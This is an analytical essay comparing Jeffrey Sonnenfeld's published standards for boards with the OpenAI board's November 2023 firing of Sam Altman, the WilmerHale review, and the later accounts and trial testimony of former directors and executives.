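# Jeffrey Sonnenfeld's criticism of the OpenAI board, compared with the former directors' accounts and the WilmerHale review

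## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and how did Sonnenfeld judge the board?

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats. The episode has two main readings. The corporate-governance reading is that it chiefly shows a board that was badly composed, badly structured or bad at removing a chief executive. The safety-oversight reading is that it chiefly shows a board trying to keep control of a company whose technology could be dangerous. Evidence for judging between them came in 2024, when OpenAI summarised a review of the firing by the law firm WilmerHale in March, and two of the former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, publicly gave their reasons in May.

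Jeffrey Sonnenfeld is a professor of management at Yale who studies chief executives and boards. Searches found no statement by him about OpenAI from the weeks of the crisis, but he set out standards for boards in general in columns about Harvard and Nvidia.

### The firing and the return

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Donors had pledged $1 billion, but by 2019 it had collected only $130 million, and its models needed far more computing power than that would buy. Altman and his colleagues therefore created a "capped-profit" subsidiary, which could raise money from investors while the nonprofit's board kept control. According to *CEO of the Year 2023*, a Time magazine profile of Altman (Bajekal and Perrigo, 2023), the earliest investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. Microsoft became the largest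 investor, at $13 billion, but had no seat on the board.

This arrangement changed whom the directors answered to. A director's fiduciary duty is a legal duty of care and loyalty, and the directors of an ordinary company must consider its shareholders' interests. OpenAI's charter read "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*). Investors who disliked a decision could not vote the directors out. Altman had presented this as a safeguard. "The board can fire me," he told a conference in June 2023. "I think that's important."

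The board had shrunk from nine members to six in the months before the firing, and the directors had argued over how to fill the empty seats. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three, who had jobs elsewhere and no financial stake in the company, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, an AI policy specialist at Georgetown University. These three and Sutskever formed the majority that removed Altman.

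On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever asked Altman to talk at noon the next day. Altman joined a video call and found every director there except Brockman. Sutskever told him that he was being fired and that the news would follow shortly. The blog post *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023) quotes OpenAI's announcement, which attributed the decision to "a deliberative review process". The board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered its work. The announcement gave no other reason and no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chair. He was supposed to stay on as an employee but quit. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard a minute before the public did, according to an Axios report that Confino cites.

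In an internal memo that weekend, the company told staff that the cause of the firing was a "breakdown in communications", not "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" (MacLellan, 2023, *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*). This contradicted many outsiders' theory that the directors thought Altman was selling the technology before it was safe. A less direct link to safety was still possible. People familiar with the board's deliberations told Bajekal and Perrigo that the four directors had decided they could not supervise OpenAI's mission under a chief executive they did not trust.

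The staff sided with Altman. On Saturday morning the directors called him. He describes the call as a request to come back, while people close to the board describe it as an attempt to stabilise the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer whom the board had made interim chief executive, joined the other executives in pressing for his return. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman and would take anyone who wanted to follow them. By the end of Monday nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever had by then publicly expressed regret for his part in the firing. Besides loyalty, the employees had a financial motive. A sale of staff shares at a valuation of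 $86 billion was due a week after the firing, and some of them stood to make millions from it.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, as PBS (2023) reported. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair the new board, alongside Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. The outgoing directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman would not get their board seats back, and the new board would oversee an independent investigation of both Altman's conduct and the decision to fire him. Altman formally resumed his post on 29 November, when Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, according to Fortune (2023). Nadella, who was not neutral because he had spent the previous weekend backing Altman against the old board, called the new board a first step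 towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance", in a post that FOX Business' *OpenAI board scrubbed stabilizing the $90B company after chaos* reproduces.

### What Sonnenfeld said about it

Sonnenfeld is a senior associate dean at the Yale School of Management, where he founded the Chief Executive Leadership Institute. In its coverage of *Firing Back*, his book with Andrew Ward about how leaders recover from career disasters, Yale Daily News (2007) described him as perhaps the school's most visible figure in the national media. In *Yale management professor: 'Harvard's board is guilty of 5 key failures'*, Sonnenfeld (2024) says he chaired a commission on chief-executive succession for the National Association of Corporate Directors and served on a national commission on university governance.

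Given that background, Sonnenfeld might well have commented on the firing, but ten searches found no remark by him on OpenAI from November or December 2023. The searches did not cover broadcast transcripts, and a professor with his media profile may have spoken on air. The claim that he judged the board to have failed therefore has no dated source. His views at the time are unknown, including on whether the directors were right to remove Altman, how they went about it, whether they had enough experience, and whether a nonprofit should have controlled such a company at all.

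Other people's criticisms cannot substitute for Sonnenfeld's. During the crisis, the magazine that regularly publishes his columns ran an article by MacLellan that quoted several governance experts on the board's mistakes, but Sonnenfeld was not one of them.

Sonnenfeld's first obvious chance to pass judgement in print came on 4 January 2024, in an annual list of chief executives who had done well or badly. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2024), in *Biggest CEO successes and setbacks*, praised the heads of Salesforce, Intel and CVS and put those of X, GameStop and Binance on the "hot seat". They mentioned neither OpenAI nor Altman, although he had been fired and reinstated the previous November. They did refer to the "crumbling" of Salesforce's $27.7 billion purchase of Slack and called the deal a pet project of Bret Taylor, but they did not mention that Taylor had become chair of OpenAI's new board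 about six weeks earlier. Because the list had only six places, Altman's absence is weak evidence of what they thought about him.

### The standards he applies to boards

Sonnenfeld published his column on Harvard on 10 January 2024, less than two months after the firing. His column on Nvidia, written with two colleagues, appeared on 17 November 2026, exactly three years after the firing. Both columns show how he judges boards in general, but neither is about OpenAI, so applying them to OpenAI is an inference.

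Harvard's president, Claudine Gay, had resigned after six months in office, following criticism of her response to antisemitism on campus and allegations of plagiarism in her research. Sonnenfeld blamed the Harvard Corporation, the university's main governing board, for five failures:

1. Diligence. He thought the search that chose Gay hasty and careless, and he noted that the board asked for her resignation two weeks after declaring its confidence in her.
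2. Responsiveness to the people with a stake in the institution. The board said nothing in public for a week after Gay's testimony to Congress, and it did not meet worried students and alumni.
3. The duty of care. Faced with the plagiarism allegations, the board denied them too early and ran a quick review where he wanted a comprehensive, independent investigation.
4. Loyalty to the mission. The board defended its president at the expense of the university's reputation for integrity. Directors' loyalty, he wrote, "should not be to protect the interest of an executive".
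5. Explanation. The board reversed its support for Gay without saying why, which made it look "capricious and confused" and left the faculty in the dark. News of the resignation leaked hours before the announcement.

Harvard is a closer parallel to OpenAI than most companies in one respect, because it is also a nonprofit with a mission and no shareholders. But Sonnenfeld thought Harvard's board kept its leader too long, whereas OpenAI's was accused of dismissing one overnight. His standards lead to mixed conclusions about OpenAI's board. The fourth favours directors who put the mission before the chief executive, which the former board believed it was doing. It is less clear that the board met the third, because the independent investigation came after the firing, as part of the deal for Altman's return.

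OpenAI's board only partly met the standard of explanation that Sonnenfeld set for Harvard's. He told Harvard's board that if it had really lost faith in Gay, "it is urgent that they say so publicly". OpenAI's directors did say publicly that they had lost confidence in Altman, but they gave no examples of the conduct that had led them to distrust him. People familiar with the proceedings told Bajekal and Perrigo that legal and confidentiality concerns made specifics difficult to share. Leaving them out is still a serious omission by the Harvard standard, because Sonnenfeld's complaint there was that silence let others supply the reasons. At OpenAI, the lack of specifics likewise left room for speculation about a vendetta or an ideological dispute.

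The second standard, responsiveness, is the hardest to apply to OpenAI. At Harvard, Sonnenfeld had in mind students, faculty, staff, alumni and donors. If investors and employees hold the same place at OpenAI, giving the largest investor a minute's notice and the staff none would look like a plain breach. Under OpenAI's charter, however, the directors owed their first duty to humanity, and many of the employees had a financial stake in the outcome. The Harvard column does not address how far a board with that duty should defer to them.

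Sonnenfeld says little about what experience directors should have, and what he does say suggests that a board shouldn't be judged by its members' careers. He wrote that he knew about half of Harvard's board well and admired them, but that he had said the same of the board of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. His explanation is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for how a group's deliberations can override its members' good sense. He gives no view of his own on board size, but he quotes William Kirby, a former Harvard dean, who thought the Harvard Corporation was too small and too remote to govern the university. If Enron is the model, some OpenAI directors' limited business experience matters less than whether the four directors, who planned in secret from their chair, ever tested each other's reasoning.

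Sonnenfeld is more definite about structure, at least about Nvidia's. Jensen Huang, the chipmaker's founder, left as chief executive on 12 November 2026. The company's announcement did not explain why, as the magazine China Entrepreneur noted in *How Did a CEO Dismissed for "Lack of Trust" Return to the Board?* (2026), which also looked back at Altman's case. Five days after Huang left, Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques (2026), in *Nvidia's tutorial on genuine good governance*, blamed his judgement and the "faulty character and faulty process of board oversight", not the formal governance structure. They were scathing about experts who proposed structural changes. One had blamed dual-class shares, which give some owners extra votes, and they pointed out that Nvidia has a single class. Another wanted an independent chair, and they answered that Nvidia already had an independent lead director.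 That reply is weaker because the two posts are different.

Sonnenfeld's defense of Nvidia does not show that he would also have dismissed concerns about OpenAI's structure. His best argument about Nvidia is that it lacked the feature under attack, whereas OpenAI really did have a nonprofit board controlling a business worth tens of billions of dollars, and the people who had funded that business had no vote. In the Nvidia column, he also assumes that an executive's first duty is to shareholders, a premise that OpenAI's founders had deliberately rejected. His habit of looking first at how the people involved behaved does carry over to OpenAI.

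The same column opposes bringing a founder back. It opens with Charles de Gaulle's line that the graveyards are full of indispensable men, and it mocks the technology investors and executives who were campaigning for Huang. As evidence that Nvidia did well without him, it cites the strong earnings and raised forecasts that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, had just reported. OpenAI had no such evidence in 2023. According to *Former OpenAI CTO recalls Altman's dismissal* (ifeng Tech, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, Murati said in June 2026 that the company would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly to get Altman back. As one of the main people behind his return, she has an interest in seeing it that way, but more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter, which suggests that the danger was real.

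## What did the WilmerHale review find, and what did it leave unsettled?

The outgoing directors had secured an investigation as part of the deal for Altman's return, and WilmerHale took three months to complete it. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the results and gave Altman back the board seat he had lost in November. WilmerHale had concluded that the former board was entitled to fire him but that his conduct did not require it to. OpenAI released no evidence with these conclusions, so outsiders still could not tell what Altman had done to lose the directors' trust.

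### Who ran the review, and how

The new board put two of its three members, Taylor and Summers, on a special committee to oversee the review. The third, D'Angelo, had voted for the firing and was not on the committee. In an OpenAI (2023) update posted on 8 December, Taylor wrote that the committee had interviewed several leading law firms before choosing two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin.

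The main source for what the WilmerHale lawyers did is OpenAI's own announcement, *Review completed & Altman, Brockman to continue to lead OpenAI* (2024). The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held "dozens of interviews" (OpenAI gave no exact number) with former directors, executives, the former board's advisers and other witnesses. They looked at management and governance problems that people had raised with the former board, and at others they found themselves. They briefed Taylor and Summers several times during the review. OpenAI said that the committee had given the lawyers the resources and authority for a comprehensive review, and that many employees had cooperated.

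### The findings

WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between the former board and Altman. It also concluded that the board's announcement of 17 November accurately stated the decision and the reasons for it. This second finding matters because many outsiders had assumed that the only reason in the announcement, Altman's lack of candour, was a cover for something else. But the directors could have described their reasons accurately and still have been wrong about Altman. OpenAI's summary contains no example of anything he told the board or kept from it.

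The lawyers also found that the decision did not stem from concerns about the safety and security of OpenAI's products, the pace of their development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. This list closely resembles the one in the memo that staff received on the weekend of the firing. The lawyers' list does not include statements to the board, as one would expect if the issue was candour with the directors.

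Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that Taylor and Summers relied on these exclusions again in May 2024, when they answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist. The exclusions are good evidence against the theory that the directors had seen a dangerous product and acted to stop it, but weaker evidence that safety had nothing to do with the firing. Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024) cites people familiar with the former board's thinking, who said the board was concerned about Altman, not the technology, but saw ensuring safe development, regardless of business concerns, as a big part of its role. Directors who see their job that way could fire a chief executive over a lack of candour alone, because they depend on him for much of what they know.

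WilmerHale found that the directors had thought the firing would ease "internal management challenges" and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. OpenAI did not say what the challenges were. According to O'Brien and Hadero's Associated Press report of March 2024, Taylor told reporters on a call that the review had found that the board "acted in good faith", a phrase that does not appear in the published summary. Good faith is a defence against the charge of a vendetta, but it does not excuse the directors for failing to anticipate the revolt when the staff share sale was only a week away.

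The review's most critical findings concern how the directors removed Altman. They acted on "an abridged timeframe", gave key stakeholders no advance notice, made no full inquiry, and gave Altman no opportunity to address their concerns. One defence of the speed and secrecy is that a chief executive who knows he is about to lose his job can rally staff and investors first, and Altman's return within days suggests that he would have succeeded. This is a weaker defence of the lack of a full inquiry. The directors could have asked outside lawyers to test the evidence discreetly before the vote, although telling more people would have increased the risk of a leak.

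These criticisms seem to conflict with WilmerHale's approval of the November announcement, in which the board claimed to have followed "a deliberative review process". Both could be right if the directors deliberated at length among themselves but investigated little, or if the lawyers were vouching only for the stated reasons and not for the description of the process. OpenAI's summary does not resolve the point.

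### Entitled to fire him, but not obliged to

WilmerHale concluded that the former board "acted within its broad discretion to terminate Mr. Altman", but that "his conduct did not mandate removal". The first finding is about whether the board could dismiss Altman, and the second is about whether it had to. Directors may be failing in their duty if they keep a chief executive who has been stealing from the company, and they breach it if they fire a good one to help a competitor. In the many cases between these extremes, directors may reasonably do either, and WilmerHale placed Altman's case there. Its finding therefore left the new board free to keep him.

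Neither half shows whether the firing was wise. That depends on how serious Altman's conduct was, whether a warning or closer supervision could have dealt with it, and how likely the company was to survive without him. People who accept every published finding could still disagree about whether to fire him.

The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal does not rule out that he lied to the board. OpenAI never stated what would mandate removal, and its summary does not explain whether "mandate" refers to the law, company policy or ordinary good practice. A lawyer could conclude that a chief executive had misled his directors on several matters and still think that the board could choose whether to remove him.

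The praise for Altman in the announcement came from the board. Taylor and Summers recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire him and Brockman, and Taylor called the pair "the right leaders for OpenAI". The summary does not attribute that opinion to WilmerHale. The full board's agreement added little, since Taylor and Summers had been two of its three members until that day.

### Altman's return to the board and the former directors' response

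Altman rejoined the board less than four months after agreeing to stay off it. The same day, OpenAI announced three new outside directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and additional committees, including one on the mission. OpenAI did not say whether the guidelines covered how to remove a chief executive.

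Altman told reporters he was "pleased this whole thing is over" and complained about leaks by "people with an agenda". He also said he could have handled a dispute with an unnamed former director "with more grace and care", and apologised. Axios reported that his critics were likely to see his return to the board as making it harder for employees to raise concerns.

Toner and McCauley responded the same day with a joint statement on X. They wished the new board well and hoped it would hold the company to its mission. They also repeated what they had told WilmerHale, that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". They gave no details, but the sentence shows that WilmerHale had heard accusations much graver than a loss of trust. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention these accusations. WilmerHale may have found them unproven, or it may have accepted some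 of them and judged that they didn't require removal. This is the most important question the review left open, because the case for the firing depends on it.

### How much weight the review can bear

The review's independence is open to doubt because Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. In The Verge's April 2026 interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, the journalist describes them as directors whom Altman "helped install". In the Economist reply, which the blog post *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* quotes, Taylor and Summers wrote that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that commissioning the review was their first step. They also pointed out that WilmerHale had interviewed both women. The two accounts are compatible, since Altman's side and the former board negotiated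 over the seats.

The position of the directors who hired WilmerHale is a bigger problem than their loyalties. Altman was already back at work, and nearly all the staff had threatened to leave without him. A finding that his conduct mandated removal would have put the directors under pressure to fire him again. This is no reason to think the lawyers bent their conclusions, but their client had a strong interest in the opposite finding and published the summary itself.

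The review also left some doubt about whether employees spoke freely. Axios reported while it was under way that Altman's critics worried current employees would hold back for fear of reprisals unless the lawyers promised them confidentiality. OpenAI's statement that many employees cooperated answers this concern only in part, because it does not specify what protection they had. The anonymous hotline came too late for them to use during the review.

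For two years, most people assumed that WilmerHale had written a full report that OpenAI was withholding. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reported that the lawyers had "submitted their report", and O'Brien and Hadero wrote that OpenAI "did not release the full report". OpenAI told Axios that it would reveal nothing beyond its blog post.

In April 2026 Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, based on interviews with more than a hundred people. Farrow told The Verge they had confirmed that WilmerHale gave its findings only in oral briefings, and that nothing came out of the review except a press release of about 800 words. He contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which filled hundreds of published pages. Many legal experts he consulted thought the lack of a written report was extraordinary.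 OpenAI's 2024 announcement fits his account, since it mentions briefings but never a report. The earlier stories may have assumed that a review of this size would produce one.

If Farrow is right, later directors have no document to consult and must rely on what someone tells them. Altman told Farrow he believed that everyone who joined the board after the review had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow that this was a lie. Farrow thinks the statement was untrue but allows that Altman may have been misinformed. An anonymous source cannot settle the dispute, but if the source is correct, directors who joined after the review have been supervising Altman without hearing what the lawyers learned about him.

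In February 2026, Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, asked a judge to keep the review from the jury in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. According to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, he argued that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary while limiting scrutiny of the review's scope and independence, and that jurors might defer to a prominent firm's reputation.

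Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers granted most of what he wanted. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), she let witnesses testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing. But she barred the defence from telling jurors that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied, because testing that claim would take "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She also saw no basis for admitting five exhibits, including draft resolutions and the press release with the results. None was a WilmerHale report, which slightly favours Farrow's account, although OpenAI could have withheld a written report as privileged.

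The judge ruled out the review's findings when deciding what jurors could fairly weigh, and she did not find that WilmerHale's lawyers had worked badly. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but that outcome does not vindicate the lawyers, because she had already excluded their findings.

### The findings and Sonnenfeld's standards

The findings relate most directly to the duty of care, one of the standards in Sonnenfeld's Harvard column, because the directors fired Altman without a full inquiry. They also didn't notify stakeholders, which relates to his standard of responsiveness, though OpenAI's charter gave priority to humanity.

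Sonnenfeld's demand for an explanation applies to both boards. WilmerHale's approval of the November announcement clears the former board of misleading the public about its reasons, but does not settle whether it said too little. The new board's summary also did not explain what Altman had done, even though the board had three months and 30,000 documents to work with.

The findings are less useful for judging whether the four directors fell into groupthink. The directors never heard Altman's answer to their concerns, though he had the most reason to dispute them. OpenAI published nothing about how hard the directors had questioned one another.

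## What reasons did Toner and McCauley give, and how have they held up?

On 28 May 2024, in an interview on the podcast The TED AI Show, Toner gave the examples that were missing from OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review. She said Altman had for years made the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). At that point the public had only her word and press reports with anonymous sources. Former directors and executives have since testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever was the first, in a deposition in October 2025, and several others testified at the trial in Oakland in May 2026.

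Most of the incidents Toner described have held up, but her account of what the executives wanted has held up less well. Sutskever's deposition shows that he checked little of the evidence he gave the board.

Toner said Altman could always give an innocent explanation for any one incident, but after years of this all four directors had stopped believing him. She did not claim that any single incident justified the firing. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her testimony, which likewise described "a pattern of behavior" and "no one single cause". Musk's defeat at the trial does not settle whether she was right, because the case concerned his claim that the company had betrayed its founding purpose.

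### ChatGPT and the startup fund

Toner's best-known example is that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter. Two other people who were on the board at the time have supported her under oath. McCauley testified that Altman had not informed the board of the decision to launch, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Shivon Zilis testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but Altman has not denied the basic fact.

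Altman disputes its importance. He said OpenAI had seen ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that its underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about release plans. The blog post *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical check of each of her claims, cites a report in The Atlantic that some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. The post argues that Altman's silence was clearly misconduct only if the directors had told him to report such releases, and nobody has produced such an instruction. The complaint Zilis described came after the launch, so it does not show that Altman had broken a rule, but it does mean he knew from then on what the directors expected. Toner testified that she had not been surprised, because she was used to the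 board being poorly informed.

Her second example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Toner said Altman never told the board he owned it, while "constantly" claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed the ownership in February 2024, saying that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to start, that the arrangement was always temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. By April he no longer owned it.

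Altman gave a different reason at the trial, according to Lopatto and Field (2026). He said he had held the role because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and giving the role to anyone else would have had adverse tax consequences. He also swore that he had never received money from the fund. The two explanations are compatible, but neither explains why he did not tell the directors. McCauley's testimony supports Toner in general terms, since she said directors worried that Altman was not disclosing potential conflicts of interest.

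Toner's claim about what Altman "constantly" said is weaker. The blog post reports finding no public statement in which he denied any financial interest. The closest was his remark at a Senate hearing, "I have no equity in OpenAI", which was true. Toner may have been referring to what he told directors in private, but she gave no example.

### Safety reviews

Toner's most serious charge was that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well these were working or what needed to change. She gave no details in May 2024, but more evidence has since emerged on this charge than on any of her others.

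OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board was an internal panel that reviewed models before release. Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist* reports a dispute over safety approvals for GPT-4 features and a Microsoft test in India that the directors had not heard about. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, confirmed under oath that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the panel evaluated it. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to set firm precedents before the technology became more powerful. TechCrunch describes the Indian release as one of the red flags that led to Altman's firing. Campbell's testimony does not establish what Altman told the directors about the release.

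Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the panel. She then checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer. When a lawyer asked her in her deposition whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No". The New Yorker's investigation had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

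Murati's account is strong evidence because she heard the statement herself, but Altman made it to her, not to the board. Sutskever described the episode in a memo to the directors, but he said in his deposition that he had heard the story from Murati, had never asked Kwon about it, and did not know whether the panel had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Sworn testimony therefore supports the view that Altman misdescribed safety procedures to a senior colleague. The claim that he repeatedly did so to the board still depends mainly on Toner.

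The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a board cannot accept a chief executive who skips a safety review and misreports whether one was required, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that they would prove their version of the facts. His reasoning is still sound, because directors who cannot test models themselves have to rely on the review process, and they lose that protection if the chief executive misleads them about it.

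### Altman's conduct after Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner published a research paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. She said Altman then "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board. By her account, the directors were already seriously discussing firing him, so this did not start the process.

The New York Times, which the blog post quotes, reported that Altman had told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal reported, more mildly, that he had left one director with a misleading impression of another's view. Both newspapers relied on anonymous sources. McCauley has since given her account under oath, so Toner now has a named witness who supports her. McCauley is the best witness to what she wanted, but a weaker one to what Altman said to someone else. The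 directors reportedly compared notes on their talks with him, and those notes would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had found it strange for a director to publish such a paper and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed Toner's possible removal with Altman and had supported it at least once. So Altman did have support from one director, and wanting Toner to leave was not in itself dishonest. The allegation is that he falsely claimed a second director also wanted her to leave.

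Altman has never accepted Toner's account. The day after the interview came out, he said he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that at the trial he spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board". He was denying intent, which does not rule out that he gave directors a false impression.

### What the executives told the board

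Toner said that in October 2023 two executives told the directors that they could not trust Altman and that he had created a toxic atmosphere. The executives, she said, used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent the directors screenshots and documents. They thought Altman was the wrong person to lead the company to artificial general intelligence and saw no point in giving him feedback.

Press reports identified the two as Sutskever and Murati. Sutskever's lawyer said it was "categorically false" that he had approached the board. Murati's lawyer said it was "flat wrong" that she had approached the board to get Altman fired or had supported its actions.

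Sutskever's testimony supports much of what Toner said. He discussed his concerns with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, and when they asked for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever said he had thought dismissal was the right response and had been considering it for at least a year. He confirmed at the trial that he had written the memo. His testimony is more credible because it did not serve his interests. He still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

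Murati agrees with Toner about Altman's behaviour but not about what the board should have done. She testified that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and was at times deceptive. Yet she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). If she was the second executive, her support for him is hard to reconcile with Toner's claim that both executives thought him unfit to lead. Murati may have changed her mind when the company seemed about to collapse, or Toner may have mistaken harsh criticism for a call to remove him. Toner says the executives later tried to minimise what they had told the board. The messages themselves would help settle this.

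The deposition also reveals a weakness in the board's case. Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, so the two executives' complaints were much weaker evidence than two separate complaints would have been. He had not spoken to several people whose experiences the memo described because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". The memo suggested other people for the directors to interview, but he did not know whether they had. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". This fits WilmerHale's finding that the directors acted without a full inquiry.

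Sutskever wrote in the memo that Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, and he did not check it with Lightcap. Toner also said in her interview that Y Combinator had fired Altman, apparently relying on later press reports, and this is the least reliable of her claims. Paul Graham, the firm's co-founder, denies that it fired Altman. He says he and his partners told Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI full-time, and would have been happy with either choice.

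Even so, part of the case against Altman came from the directors' own experience, not from Murati. They knew he had not told them about ChatGPT, and McCauley knew what she had and had not said about Toner.

### Why the directors told almost no one

Toner said the directors believed that if Altman had "any inkling" of their plans, he would do everything in his power to stop them. They therefore told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers. Sutskever gave much the same reason under oath for not sending Altman his memo, saying that Altman would "find a way" to make the discussions "disappear". He had waited to propose a dismissal until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

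McCauley's testimony suggests that the fear was reasonable. She said that after the firing, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Her account was secondhand, but it is consistent with how quickly Altman returned.

The argument justifies secrecy only before the vote, because once Altman knew, the directors no longer needed to hide their reasons from him. Yet he testified that they would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid. Lopatto (2026) reported that Nadella, who also got no details, told the court that the board had seemed to him "sort of amateur city". In their letter, employees complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, although the directors had a 52-page memo at the time. Sutskever had sent it as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks.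 The directors may have been protecting Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive, since the memo was full of her screenshots. But Murati wanted fuller reasons, and she testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

Toner, by contrast, said employees revolted because they heard that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned with a board of his choosing, and because many who had bad experiences with him were too afraid of retaliation to speak up. Some surely were afraid, but nobody has shown how many of the more than 700 signatories were.

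She was right that there were other options, although one of them, a merger with Anthropic, would probably have alarmed the staff further. Sutskever testified that over the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a proposal for the rival company, founded by former OpenAI employees, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had suggested it. He opposed the idea, recalled Toner as the most supportive director, and said the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. He also recalled executives warning at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

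### From OpenAI to all AI companies

Two days before the interview appeared, The Economist published *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (Toner and McCauley, 2024). The former directors wrote that they had joined the board hoping OpenAI's structure could be a model for others, but experience had persuaded them that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They called for government regulation. They also stood by the firing, as Business Insider reported, and complained that OpenAI had published few specifics from the WilmerHale review.

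Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI, and they cited the review. The review is a poor rebuttal to Toner's examples, because its published summary discusses none of them. But it was awkward for the former directors to complain about specifics, given their own silence in 2023.

The case for their wider conclusion is that OpenAI was an unusually favourable test, because its structure shielded the directors from investors. If directors with that protection could not make a dismissal last a week, boards without it are unlikely to do better. Employees' financial interest in the staff share sale also contributed to the reversal. Because Toner and McCauley wrote "reliably", one failure under such favourable conditions is strong evidence for their claim.

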